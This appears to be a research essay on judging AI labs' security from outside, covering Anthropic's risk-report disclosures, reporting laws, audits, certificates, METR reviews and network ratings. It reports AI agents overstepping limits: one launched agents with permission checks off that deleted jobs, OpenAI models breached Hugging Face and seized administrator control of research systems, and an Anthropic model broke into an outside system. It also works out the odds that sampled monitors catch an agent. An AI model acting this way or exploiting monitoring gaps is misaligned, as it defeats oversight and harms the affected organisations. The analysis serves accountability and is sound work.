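Elsewhere Anthropic disclosed more. An employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off. Staff found out when one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but can't confirm this because it has no record to check. It has since added blocks that would very likely prevent a repeat, but its monitoring still does not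 cover every employee or every use of such clusters.

This is probably the most valuable passage in the report for judging insider controls. Anthropic did not specify the resources, so it is unclear whether the cluster held model weights. Even so, a dishonest employee in the same position could also have run agents there without any record, and would have avoided deleting anything.

Anthropic's disclosed sampling rates let readers estimate how likely its monitors are to catch an agent misbehaving. Its fuller monitor, which reads both prompts and answers, samples a quarter of potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. A simpler monitor reads 5% of answers that involve tools and extended reasoning. If an agent outside the common tools made ten requests, and the sampling is random, the chance that either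 monitor would read at least one of them ranges from 2% if none involved extended reasoning to about 41% if all did. The chance of catching the agent is lower, because a monitor may read misbehaviour without recognising it.

### Changes from February

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is useful to compare with the August version because, between the two, the company discovered that its filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the lapse lasted eleven months and involved roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors. The same setting disabled both the filters and the log of what they would have caught.

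Anthropic then had a model search the stored conversations. It flagged 1,197, and all but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In February, Anthropic had rated this kind of risk "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. In August, it raised the February rating to "low".

The filters don't protect the model weights, but their failure matters here because a control was off for eleven months while Anthropic believed it was on. The same could be true of a control on the weights. Anthropic drew that inference itself, writing that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

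Labs can change their definitions as well as their ratings. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Two reports could both give a rating of "low" under different definitions, so an assessor has to compare the definitions before the ratings.

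A lab can also choose which time interval to emphasise. The report describes contractors who exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and used models outside their assigned work, apparently the Mythos Preview case that Bloomberg had revealed in April. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which is good evidence that it responded quickly. But that figure leaves out the several weeks the route had been open before an outside tip alerted the company, so it is no evidence of how well Anthropic detects misuse.

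Outsiders cannot tell how representative these admissions are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought moderately better of the company, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. There is some reason to doubt that assumption. Anthropic had one of its own models review the draft with access to internal records, and published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents. METR later reviewed part of the report with access to some withheld examples, but most readers have only the public version.

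### What the law requires

Four sets of rules could require a lab to report a security failure. The table shows how each would apply to a theft of model weights.

| Rule | When a lab must report a theft of weights | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
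| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | An annual report by that office |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | If it is a serious breach, for labs that signed the code | The European Commission's AI Office, within 5 days | Normally nothing |
| SEC rule for listed companies | If a reasonable investor would think it important | A public filing, within four business days of the company deciding that it is material | The filing |

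The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by the harm they cause. The voluntary code, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and names the theft of model weights as an example.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and used them quietly. California would not require a report, because nobody had been hurt, and neither would New York. Ordinary data-breach laws cover personal information, not model weights. OpenAI would have to inform the AI Office under the code, but the public would hear nothing. If the weights were Anthropic's, the SEC rule would apply, and Anthropic could hardly argue that the theft of its main product was immaterial. The US attorney general could still delay the filing on national security grounds.

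The absence of a public report under the state laws is therefore no evidence of good security. California's annual summary will not name companies, so it can help readers estimate how common incidents are but not judge a particular lab.

### How a serious incident can escape the rules

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies state reporting laws to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, published the analysis in July, within days of OpenAI's announcement. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, in four categories. Three of these require actual harm, such as injury or death, and the breach caused none.

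The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena found it debatable whether the models had deceived their developer, since the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The breach happened during a test, but the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the catastrophe condition was the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

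Their deeper objection is that the rule makes a lab decide whether an incident involved deception or a greater risk before it owes anyone a report, even though a regulator usually needs the details of the incident to judge that. When a report is due, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

OpenAI's August technical report weakens part of this argument. It describes agents that communicated without authorisation and took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research environment. This looks more like subverting a developer's controls than what the July accounts described, but the catastrophe condition is still in doubt. The new facts also support the objection about order, since OpenAI published them by choice, five weeks after its first announcement.

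Arnold and Llerena propose that labs report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including thefts of model weights that have not led to harm. But a rule that covered anything unexpected could overwhelm a small state office. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them harmless. Arnold and Llerena anticipate part of this problem. They suggest periodic reports for most events and urgent notices only for the worst, and they want regulators to be able to adjust the list of reportable events as they learn which ones matter.

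### Incidents that companies kept quiet

Companies seem to withhold the worse incidents when the law lets them. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed US companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld one was discovered. The economists infer that managers hide the more severe attacks, and estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already put the chance of one at around 40%.

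The study necessarily omits attacks that nobody uncovered. Some of the 3.6% may also reflect a penalty for concealment rather than the severity of the attacks. Either explanation is a problem for an assessor who relies on voluntary disclosure.

On these figures, a company can expect to lose less by hiding an attack than by disclosing it. If it expects to lose 0.7% by disclosing and 3.6% if it hides the attack and is caught, hiding has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of exposure is below 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). That assumes equally severe attacks. If disclosing a severe attack would cost 2%, the threshold rises to 56% (2 divided by 3.6). Companies therefore have the most incentive to hide severe attacks, which are the ones outsiders most need to hear about.

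Legal penalties can discourage companies from hiding breaches. Hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers in 2016, and the company paid them $100,000 and kept quiet for a year. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Hiding a breach can therefore put executives at personal risk, but Uber was already under investigation when its security chief kept the breach from the authorities. No one has shown that OpenAI's executives had to tell anyone outside the company about the 2023 break-in to its messaging system.

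### Do safer organisations report more?

Hospitals provide the best-known evidence that they do. In *Learning From Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer drug errors but found that they had higher recorded rates. Interviews and observation suggested that this was because nurses in those teams were less afraid to talk about mistakes, though the study covered only eight hospital units. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) found that English hospitals with more reports scored better on managing risk but did not have lower mortality. A later study by Howell and colleagues similarly found almost no relation between reporting rates and deaths.

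A lab that publishes many incidents has probably made it easy for staff to report them. That should improve its controls eventually, but it doesn't mean the controls work now.

Aviation has better evidence on what makes people report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US government then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots distrusted it while the regulator ran it, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA cautions against using the number of reports to measure how often something happens.

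In 2001, Denmark changed its law to require air traffic controllers to report incidents and to protect those who reported promptly from punishment. According to the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of that increase probably came from incidents that would previously have gone unreported.

### The price of candour

Labs have no such protection. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a US congressman, sent Anthropic questions about the test incidents it had disclosed. Anthropic replied, and Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the response was insufficient. He wanted the logs, and asked how often Anthropic's models had left their authorised environments and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. These are good questions, and an assessor would want the answers too. But Casar could ask them only because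 Anthropic had searched its records and published what it found, so a lab that had never searched would not have faced them.

Economists have a standard argument that firms should gain nothing by staying silent. If outsiders know that every lab holds a record of its lapses, the lab with the best record will publish it to stand out. Outsiders then think worse of the labs that remain silent, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst is left. The argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a silent lab is hiding information or has none. This is true of security, because a lab may not have noticed its own lapses. A lab that is hiding a bad record can therefore be mistaken for one that doesn't know its record.

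Mandatory reporting is the usual reply, but it only partly solves the problem. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that US state laws requiring companies to notify the victims of data breaches cut the resulting identity theft by about 6%. A reporting law also applies only to what a company knows. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the lab discovers the incident, and the SEC's four-day deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is material. If reporting an incident leads to punishment, a company's lawyers may prefer that it not look hard for incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that labs have a similar reason to do risk assessments badly, or skip them, if the results trigger a report and the law sets no minimum standard.

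Giving labs credit for prompt reports helps only if observers do it carefully. A lab could gain a reputation for honesty by reporting trivial incidents while withholding a serious one. Amir, Levi and Livne found roughly this behaviour. Disclosure deserves most credit when the lapse is embarrassing and outsiders were unlikely to discover it. By that standard, Anthropic earned considerable credit for disclosing the eleven months without filters, but very little for disclosing the contractors' use of Mythos Preview, which Bloomberg had reported four months earlier.

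Credit for admitting a lapse should also go to the lab's disclosure rate, not its controls, because the admission doesn't make them stronger. An assessor who rates the two separately can mark Anthropic down for an unmonitored cluster and still trust its next report more than a rival's lack of one.

Denmark's controllers had a duty to report and were protected when they did. AI labs would also need a duty to look for incidents. According to Anthropic's account to Casar, one of its models broke into an outside system in April 2026, and the company did not notice for about three months. A reporting law would not have revealed the break-in sooner, because Anthropic did not start searching its records until 23 July.

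## What audits and control reports reveal

A lab writes its own disclosures, so an assessor would also want evidence from outsiders who have seen its controls. Financial auditors, firms that issue security certificates and research groups such as METR all get some access. Auditors have by far the longest record, having published opinions on the financial controls of thousands of US companies a year since 2004. Researchers have tested whether the flaws auditors report predict later problems.

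### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its Sections 302 and 404 concern a company's controls over financial reporting, the routines that keep its published accounts accurate.

Section 302 requires top executives to state in their quarterly and annual reports whether these controls work. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, note that executives who knowingly certify a report that breaks the rules risk up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

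Section 404 requires management to assess the controls formally once a year. At all but the smallest companies, the outside auditor must also test them and publish an opinion. Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich (2007) explain in *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control* that before Section 404, auditors checked the accounts but did not have to test the process that produced them.

An auditor who finds even one material weakness at the end of the financial year issues an adverse opinion, meaning the controls were ineffective. The accounts may still be correct, because the auditor may have caught any errors by other means. A company that repairs a weakness before year-end can get a clean opinion, even if the control was broken for most of the year.

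### Do reported weaknesses predict fraud?

*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) compared 14,093 auditor opinions from 2004 to 2007 with the accounting frauds that came to light in the three years after each opinion. It counted frauds that led to a settled shareholder lawsuit or to a government enforcement action that alleged intent. In 115 of the 127 cases, the accusers named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

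An auditor who already knows about a fraud will report weak controls. To exclude such cases, the economists counted only frauds that became public at least a week after the opinion. The median gap was 464 days, so most of these auditors probably did not know about the fraud when they gave their opinions.

| Auditor's opinion | Fraud revealed within three years | No fraud revealed | Total | Share with fraud |
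|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one material weakness | 36 | 1,452 | 1,488 | 2.4% |
| No material weakness | 189 | 12,416 | 12,605 | 1.5% |
| All opinions | 225 | 13,868 | 14,093 | 1.6% |

Of the 225 yearly opinions that preceded a fraud, 36 (16%) contained a warning. Dividing those 36 warnings by the 127 frauds would not give the share of frauds that had a warning, because one fraud can follow two or three opinions on the same company. The result, 28%, would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

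According to the table, auditors reported a material weakness in 16.0% of the opinions that preceded a fraud and in 10.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A reported weakness therefore raises the probability of a revealed fraud from the base rate of 1.6% to 2.4%, while a clean opinion lowers it only to 1.5%.

These raw figures understate the link between control weaknesses and fraud because they don't account for company size. Large companies have fewer reported weaknesses but more revealed frauds. When Donelson and his colleagues paired each company that had a weakness with a similar one that had none, fraud followed 2.49% of the opinions in the first group, 2.7 times the 0.92% in the second. Size distorts comparisons between AI labs in the same way.

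Even by the stronger figure, a reported weakness is a poor predictor of fraud. More than 97% of the companies with a reported weakness had no revealed fraud within three years, and 84% of the opinions that came before a fraud contained no warning. The 97% figure would be somewhat lower if every fraud came to light, since only about a third normally do.

A published weakness might also attract investigators, who would then find more fraud at these companies even if those companies committed no more of it than others. Donelson and colleagues checked for this by reading the legal complaints. Only three of the 36 mentioned the auditor's finding, and the result held when those three were excluded. The researchers also used a score that flags suspicious patterns in the accounts and doesn't depend on an investigation. It averaged 1.41 at companies with a reported weakness and 0.60 at the matched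 companies. The link between reported weaknesses and fraud is therefore probably real, though weak.

### Company-wide flaws matter more than local ones

The type of weakness made a large difference. Some weaknesses affected the whole company, such as unqualified accounting staff, an ineffective internal audit team or ethical problems among employees. Others affected one process or account, such as how the company recorded inventory.

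Company-wide weaknesses, but not purely local ones, measurably predicted fraud that was already under way when the auditor reported. The odds of such fraud were about 2.4 times as high when these were present, after adjustment for company size and other differences. Of the 27 opinions that reported a weakness during an undiscovered fraud, only five included one in the area where the fraud took place. Weaknesses that affected more areas of the accounts were no better at predicting fraud than those that affected fewer.

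Donelson and his colleagues conclude that company-wide flaws give dishonest managers an opportunity to cheat anywhere. They tested a rival explanation, that a weakness is a symptom of careless or dishonest management. If that were true, weaknesses should also predict frauds that began later and lawsuits over misleading statements unrelated to the accounts, but the weaknesses predicted neither.

This is a reason to ask how far a flaw at an AI lab extends before asking what it affected. An open internet connection in one set of tests is a local flaw. If on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, they may habitually treat every alert that way, which would give an insider an opening anywhere in the company. This is only an analogy, however, because the company-wide flaws in the study were mostly shortages of trained accountants.

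### Weaknesses that auditors missed

If most frauds came without a warning, auditors may have overlooked existing weaknesses. The accounting researchers Rice and Weber tested this in 2012 by looking at companies that later had to correct their accounts, since a serious accounting error is itself a sign that a control had failed. Most of these errors had no reported weakness at the time, according to Calvin's summary of their result in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk* (2017).

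Calvin then measured how late auditors were to report weaknesses at companies that corrected their accounts. In only about 4% of cases, the auditor had reported a weakness in the affected area during the same year. In roughly another 30%, the auditor reported one one to three years later, and in the remaining 66%, the auditor reported none within three years.

Auditors of large companies have only weeks to finish their work after the year ends. Once they have found one weakness, the rules let them decide whether to look for more, and Calvin thinks many put off looking until the next audit. In a sample of 8,648 yearly opinions, auditors who reported a weakness were more likely to report new ones the following year. Some of the new weaknesses had probably existed the year before, because they were associated with errors in that year's accounts.

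The first weakness found is therefore a reason to expect others. Anthropic drew the same conclusion from its disabled biological-weapons filters. Calvin's figures also explain why a clean opinion hardly lowers the probability of fraud. Auditors spot so few failures at the time that they give clean opinions to most companies with weak controls.

### From accounts to data breaches

Accounting fraud differs greatly from the theft of model weights, and few of the weaknesses that companies report involve computers. Of the 493 material weaknesses that Ge and McVay collected from 261 companies' disclosures between 2002 and 2004, only 14 (2.8%) concerned technology. Most of the 493 came from a shortage of accounting staff or skills. The technology share was probably higher in the first year of auditor testing, because a study of 58 companies with weaknesses found problems with information systems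 at seven of them (12%).

Hermanson and colleagues classified 254 technology weaknesses that auditors reported at 109 companies. The largest identifiable group (72) concerned access to systems and data. Employees could open programs unrelated to their jobs, companies failed to remove dismissed employees' access rights, and nobody regularly reviewed who had access to what. At one insurer, the head of IT had the highest level of network access and also supported the company's databases, so no one else could check his work.

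These were small companies, with a median market value of about $213 million. They averaged nearly five material weaknesses each, only about half of which concerned technology. A company with poor access controls usually had other problems.

One analysis matched publicly reported security breaches with the companies' Sarbanes-Oxley reports. Auditors had given adverse opinions in all the cases involving stolen credit card data and in about 33% of those involving insiders. In breaches involving a portable device, such as a lost laptop, they had judged the controls effective 88% of the time.

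These percentages need to be compared with the overall share of adverse opinions, which fell from 16.5% in 2004 to 7.3% in 2007 in the sample of Donelson and his colleagues. At those rates, 33% would make an adverse opinion two to four and a half times as common before or around an insider breach as in general. The 12% for portable devices is within that range, so those opinions contained practically no information about lost laptops. That is reasonable, since an auditor of financial controls has no particular reason to look at laptops.

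The insider figure is uncertain because the background rate comes from a different group of companies, and because an auditor who hears of a breach may report a weakness as a result. The same analysis estimated that breaches of all kinds are only about 8.5% more frequent at companies with adverse opinions. It found auditors poor at spotting the weaknesses behind hacking, malware and accidental leaks. An adverse opinion is therefore more likely to be useful evidence about insiders than about other security risks.

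Audits may also make a company safer, whatever opinion the auditor gives. In *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, Liu (2025) studied companies whose auditors improved their testing of IT controls after government-appointed inspectors criticised it or after a breach at a different client. These companies were significantly less likely to suffer a breach. Liu focused on improvements prompted from outside the company because careful companies may choose careful auditors. A simple comparison of companies with good and bad auditors would therefore prove little.

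Accounting partners and others in the industry gave Liu two possible reasons for this. Financial data often sit on systems connected to a company's other systems, so what an auditor learns by testing them can help protect other data. Companies also have a reason to tighten their controls when they know they will be tested. Liu could not observe companies' internal procedures directly and doesn't claim that auditing is the best way to prevent breaches. Outsiders may also struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, because a company may publish a clean opinion after either.

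### How much of this applies to AI labs

Researchers can't repeat these studies on AI labs because there are too few labs and too few known thefts. An assessor has to judge how well the findings apply to labs.

The fraud study counts against inferring bad protection of the weights from bad financial controls. That inference assumes that managers who neglect one kind of control will neglect others. Donelson and his colleagues tested whether control weaknesses reveal the character of management, and found no support for the idea even within corporate misconduct. If the effect is too weak to predict a misleading press release, it would be surprising if it predicted the theft of a model.

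A weakness in access control deserves more weight than one in tax accounting, because a lab's accountants and researchers may log in through the same account system, and the same team may remove people's access when they leave. If an auditor reports that former employees can still open the company's ledger, some of them may also be able to open research storage.

The controls also have to stop different people. Most of the frauds in the study involved top executives, who can override almost any control. A lab's executives have good reason to keep thieves away from the weights, so they are less likely to undermine those controls on purpose. They may still do so by accident when security delays a release.

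Alphabet, Google's parent company, received clean audit opinions on its financial controls for both 2022 and 2023, the years when Linwei Ding was uploading Google's confidential AI files to a personal account. The auditor had not been asked to look for such uploads, so missing them was not a mistake.

An adverse opinion that cites access rights or a company-wide shortage of competent staff might reasonably count as evidence of weak insider controls at odds of 1.5 or 2 to 1. Those odds are a judgement based on the studies above, not a measurement. An adverse opinion about a single account should count for almost nothing, and so should any clean opinion. Anthropic will not have an audit opinion of this kind to weigh until about 2028.

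### Security certificates

Business customers often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, both of which deal directly with security. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.

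ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifying body checks that a company has a system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. Because each company decides which risks to accept, two certified companies can have very different levels of protection.

By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were both telling business customers that they had SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Companies generally show the full SOC 2 report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so the public learns that a report exists, but not which controls the accountants tested or which ones failed.

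Having a certificate is weak evidence of strong controls, since nearly every company that sells software to large businesses needs one. If, to use invented figures, 95% of labs with strong controls and 85% of labs with weak controls had one, a certificate would favour strong controls by only 1.1 to 1. A large lab's lack of a certificate would be stronger evidence, favouring weak controls by 3 to 1.

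An assessor who can see the full report, perhaps as a customer or a regulator, can learn much more from it. The table lists questions to ask.

| Question | Why the answer matters | A lapse from 2026 that illustrates it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the systems covered include research clusters and weight storage? | A report on a lab's paid services can leave them out | OpenAI had copies of a dangerous model in ordinary research storage |
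| Does the report cover suppliers? | A company may exclude its suppliers' controls and rely on their own reports | Outsiders used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access |
| Which dates does it cover? | A report can predate a major change or a major failure | Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April |
| Which tests failed, and what did management reply? | A failed test shows where a control is weak, and the reply shows whether anyone repaired it | OpenAI's staff received an alert in June but let the test continue |

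Scope matters first because a lab can have a perfect report on its customer-facing service without anyone having examined the computers that train its models. For ISO 27001, the certificate states the scope, and a statement of applicability lists which of the standard's controls the company uses and gives the reasons for leaving any out.

A report with a few failed tests can be more reassuring than one with none. Accountants test a sample, and a small sample can easily miss occasional failures. Suppose a lab requires two people to approve every change to sensitive code, and the accountants check 25 changes. If staff break the rule 5% of the time, the sample has a 72% chance of including at least one violation. If they break it 1% of the time, the chance is 22%. By the exact formula for zero events, 25 clean tests are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, which is weak assurance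 for a control on model weights, where one failure may be enough to lose them.

The accountants also test only the controls the company describes to them. Such a review would have missed the lack of biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, for instance, unless somebody had listed those filters as a control. Certificates are better evidence that a lab does routine tasks, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, than that it has anticipated every kind of attack.

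### METR's view from inside Anthropic

AI companies have begun to let outside researchers check some of their safety claims, which occasionally makes it possible to compare what the public sees of a lab with what insiders see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They had read the internal version of the report.

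They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider reading the published report would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly.

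Such a review may not be fully independent. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

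Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes. Because such pressure would normally make a reviewer too lenient, the negative verdict on the monitoring is more credible, and the agreement that overall risk was low is somewhat less credible.

Other reviews had different terms. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, and listed how the reviews differed. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version of that report with METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined, in November, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative,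 saying the details could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on missing evidence.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Again, people with inside access were less reassured than readers of Anthropic's own account would have been.

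The October review concerned models that misbehave, so it provides no direct evidence about whether a thief could copy the weights, but it is more relevant to detection. Anthropic's August report describes its monitoring of internal AI use in an appendix to the section that METR reviewed, and Anthropic would need the same monitoring to catch an employee who used an AI agent to search for secrets. An assessor should therefore lower the estimate of Anthropic's ability to catch insiders a little further than its public admissions suggest. The review was also, in METR's words, "relatively lightweight", and METR saw only what Anthropic had put in the internal report, so a fuller inspection might have found more. Since there is no reason to think Anthropic's public account is unusually flattering, an assessor should discount the accounts of labs that have never allowed such a comparison at least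 as much.

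## Outside security ratings and what they predict

Auditors and reviewers such as METR need a company's permission to look inside it, but security rating companies work without permission by scanning the parts of its network that anyone can reach over the internet. They turn the results into a score and sell it to insurers and business customers. Non-profit groups also grade AI labs on how safely they operate, and security experts have placed the leading labs on RAND's scale. Most of these ratings measure something other than a lab's internal security controls.

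### How a network-based rating is made

A rating company first has to work out which internet addresses belong to an organisation. According to *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019), one researcher at the rating company Bitsight looked up an organisation's websites and subsidiaries and searched public registers for the blocks of addresses they owned, and a second checked the list. By 2015 Bitsight had assigned 1.8 billion addresses to owners, 42% of all addresses in the older of the internet's two address formats.

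The rating company then scans those addresses for faults. Common ones are expired security certificates, outdated encryption and services that should not be open to the whole internet, such as a company database.

The rating company also looks for signs that attackers already control some of the organisation's machines. Infected computers contact a server for instructions, often at a web address that the malware generates by a formula. Researchers who work out the formula can register some of those addresses and see which machines connect. Blacklists of computers that send spam or host fake login pages provide similar evidence. The company then adjusts the counts for the organisation's size and combines them into a score, giving the most serious signs the most weight.

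The score measures symptoms of neglect. An expired certificate on a public website would hardly help anyone steal an AI model, but it lowers the score because an organisation that neglects its certificates may neglect other things too.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tested whether such signs can forecast security incidents. They collected 258 measurements for each organisation. Five concerned badly configured systems, one was the organisation's size, 180 were daily counts over 60 days of its IP addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and hostile scanning, and 72 described how those counts rose and fell. The researchers trained a model on earlier incidents from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on later ones.

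The model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident, and 10% of those that did not. At a stricter setting, the rates were 88% and 4%. In the largest set of incidents, forecasts up to a year ahead worked about as well as forecasts one month ahead.

The length and frequency of an organisation's bad periods on the blacklists contributed about twice as much to the forecast as the number of blacklisted machines. Liu and colleagues think this reflects how quickly the organisation cleans up.

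The comparison group made the forecasts look better than they would for an AI lab. The organisations without incidents were chosen at random from about 2.9 million owners of internet addresses, and many were presumably too small to interest an attacker. Other researchers later tested a method that used only the settings of internet-facing machines, without blacklists. It classified about 73% of organisations correctly and raised false alarms for 25% of those without an incident. It did worst when the comparison group was leading security companies, because differences in size had helped it tell victims from randomly chosen organisations. An assessor comparing OpenAI with Google faces this harder problem.

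The incidents were also unlike the theft of model weights. In the largest of the three datasets, more than half were attacks on web applications, and only 16 of roughly 700 were espionage. Liu and colleagues left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders. Two of the seven researchers worked at a company called QuadMetrics and may have had a commercial interest in the result.

### What a flag means when breaches are rare

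A model that catches 90% of victims sounds as if it would be right about most of the companies it flags. It would be wrong about most of them, because so few companies have a breach. Suppose that 2% of companies have one in a given year, and that the model works exactly as Liu and colleagues found. For 1,000 companies, the results would be:

| | Breached | Not breached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
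| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged companies, or about 16%, have a breach. The flag is still useful evidence, because companies with a breach are nine times as likely to be flagged as companies without one (90% against 10%). A flag raises the probability of a breach from 2% to 16%, while a company without a flag has only a 0.2% chance of one.

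The result depends heavily on the base rate and the false-alarm rate. At the stricter setting, 31% of flagged companies would have a breach. If only one company in 1,000 had a breach each year, less than 1% of the companies flagged at the original setting would have one. With the error rates of the later test, a flag would raise the probability of a breach from 2% to only about 5%.

The low base rate also makes "90% accuracy" a poor summary of such a model. Reported victims made up far less than 1% of the organisations in the data. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model that classified every organisation as safe would be more than 99% accurate but would identify no victims.

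They consider a missed victim worse than a false alarm, since a forecast is meant to prompt precautions. That is reasonable for a company that checks its own systems after a flag, but less so for an outsider who publishes a judgement about a lab, because five out of six such judgements would be wrong in the 2% example.

Famous breaches can make a rating look more impressive than it is. With a threshold of 0.85, the model would have flagged four of the five biggest breaches of 2014 and missed the retailer Target, which scored 0.84. However, about 10% of organisations without a reported incident also scored above the threshold. For the bank JPMorgan Chase, the model had to rate the network of a company that hosted services for it instead of the bank's own network.

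### Careless in one thing, careless in another

Network ratings rely on the idea that visible and hidden faults have a common cause, which Edwards and colleagues call "security immaturity". They tested this idea using Bitsight's 2015 data on 36,982 organisations, including all of the Fortune 500. They measured poor security by the number of infections per employee from any of 120 botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and compared this with several visible signs.

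| Visible sign | Correlation with infections |
|---|---|
| Files shared over BitTorrent, per employee | 0.725 |
| Badly configured encryption | 0.176 |
| Faulty certificates | 0.174 |
| Risky services open to the internet | 0.138 |
| Safer, encrypted services | −0.151 |

File sharing has by far the strongest correlation with infections, but it is poor evidence of a common cause. Earlier research that Edwards and colleagues cite found malware in as many as 35% of files shared this way, so file sharing may infect computers directly. The other signs provide a cleaner test of a common cause, because a faulty certificate can't infect anything. Their correlations with infections are real but weak. Squaring those correlations shows that each sign shares roughly 2% to 3% of its variation with infections.

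Edwards and colleagues calculate that organisations that allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those that block it. This figure is easy to misread because, in their equation, it applies to an organisation with one shared file per employee. Among organisations with any file sharing, 90% had fewer than 0.02 shared files per employee, and at 0.02 the same equation gives a multiple of about 12.

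An assessor can infer weak protection of model weights from a fault on a lab's website only if the two share a strong common cause. These results suggest that the common cause is weak even for infections of ordinary computers, which are much closer to the visible faults than a theft of weights would be. BitTorrent is probably rare on work computers at AI labs, so the assessor would have to rely on the weaker signs.

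Jacobs worked at Bitsight at the time, and Bitsight supplied the data. Even so, the study includes results unfavourable to the method. For example, organisations with infections did not have more badly configured encryption than those without, and most of the signs predicted infections in only some industries.

### The rating companies' own tests

Bitsight also publishes a list of tests that compare its ratings with breaches.

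| Who did the test | Result |
|---|---|
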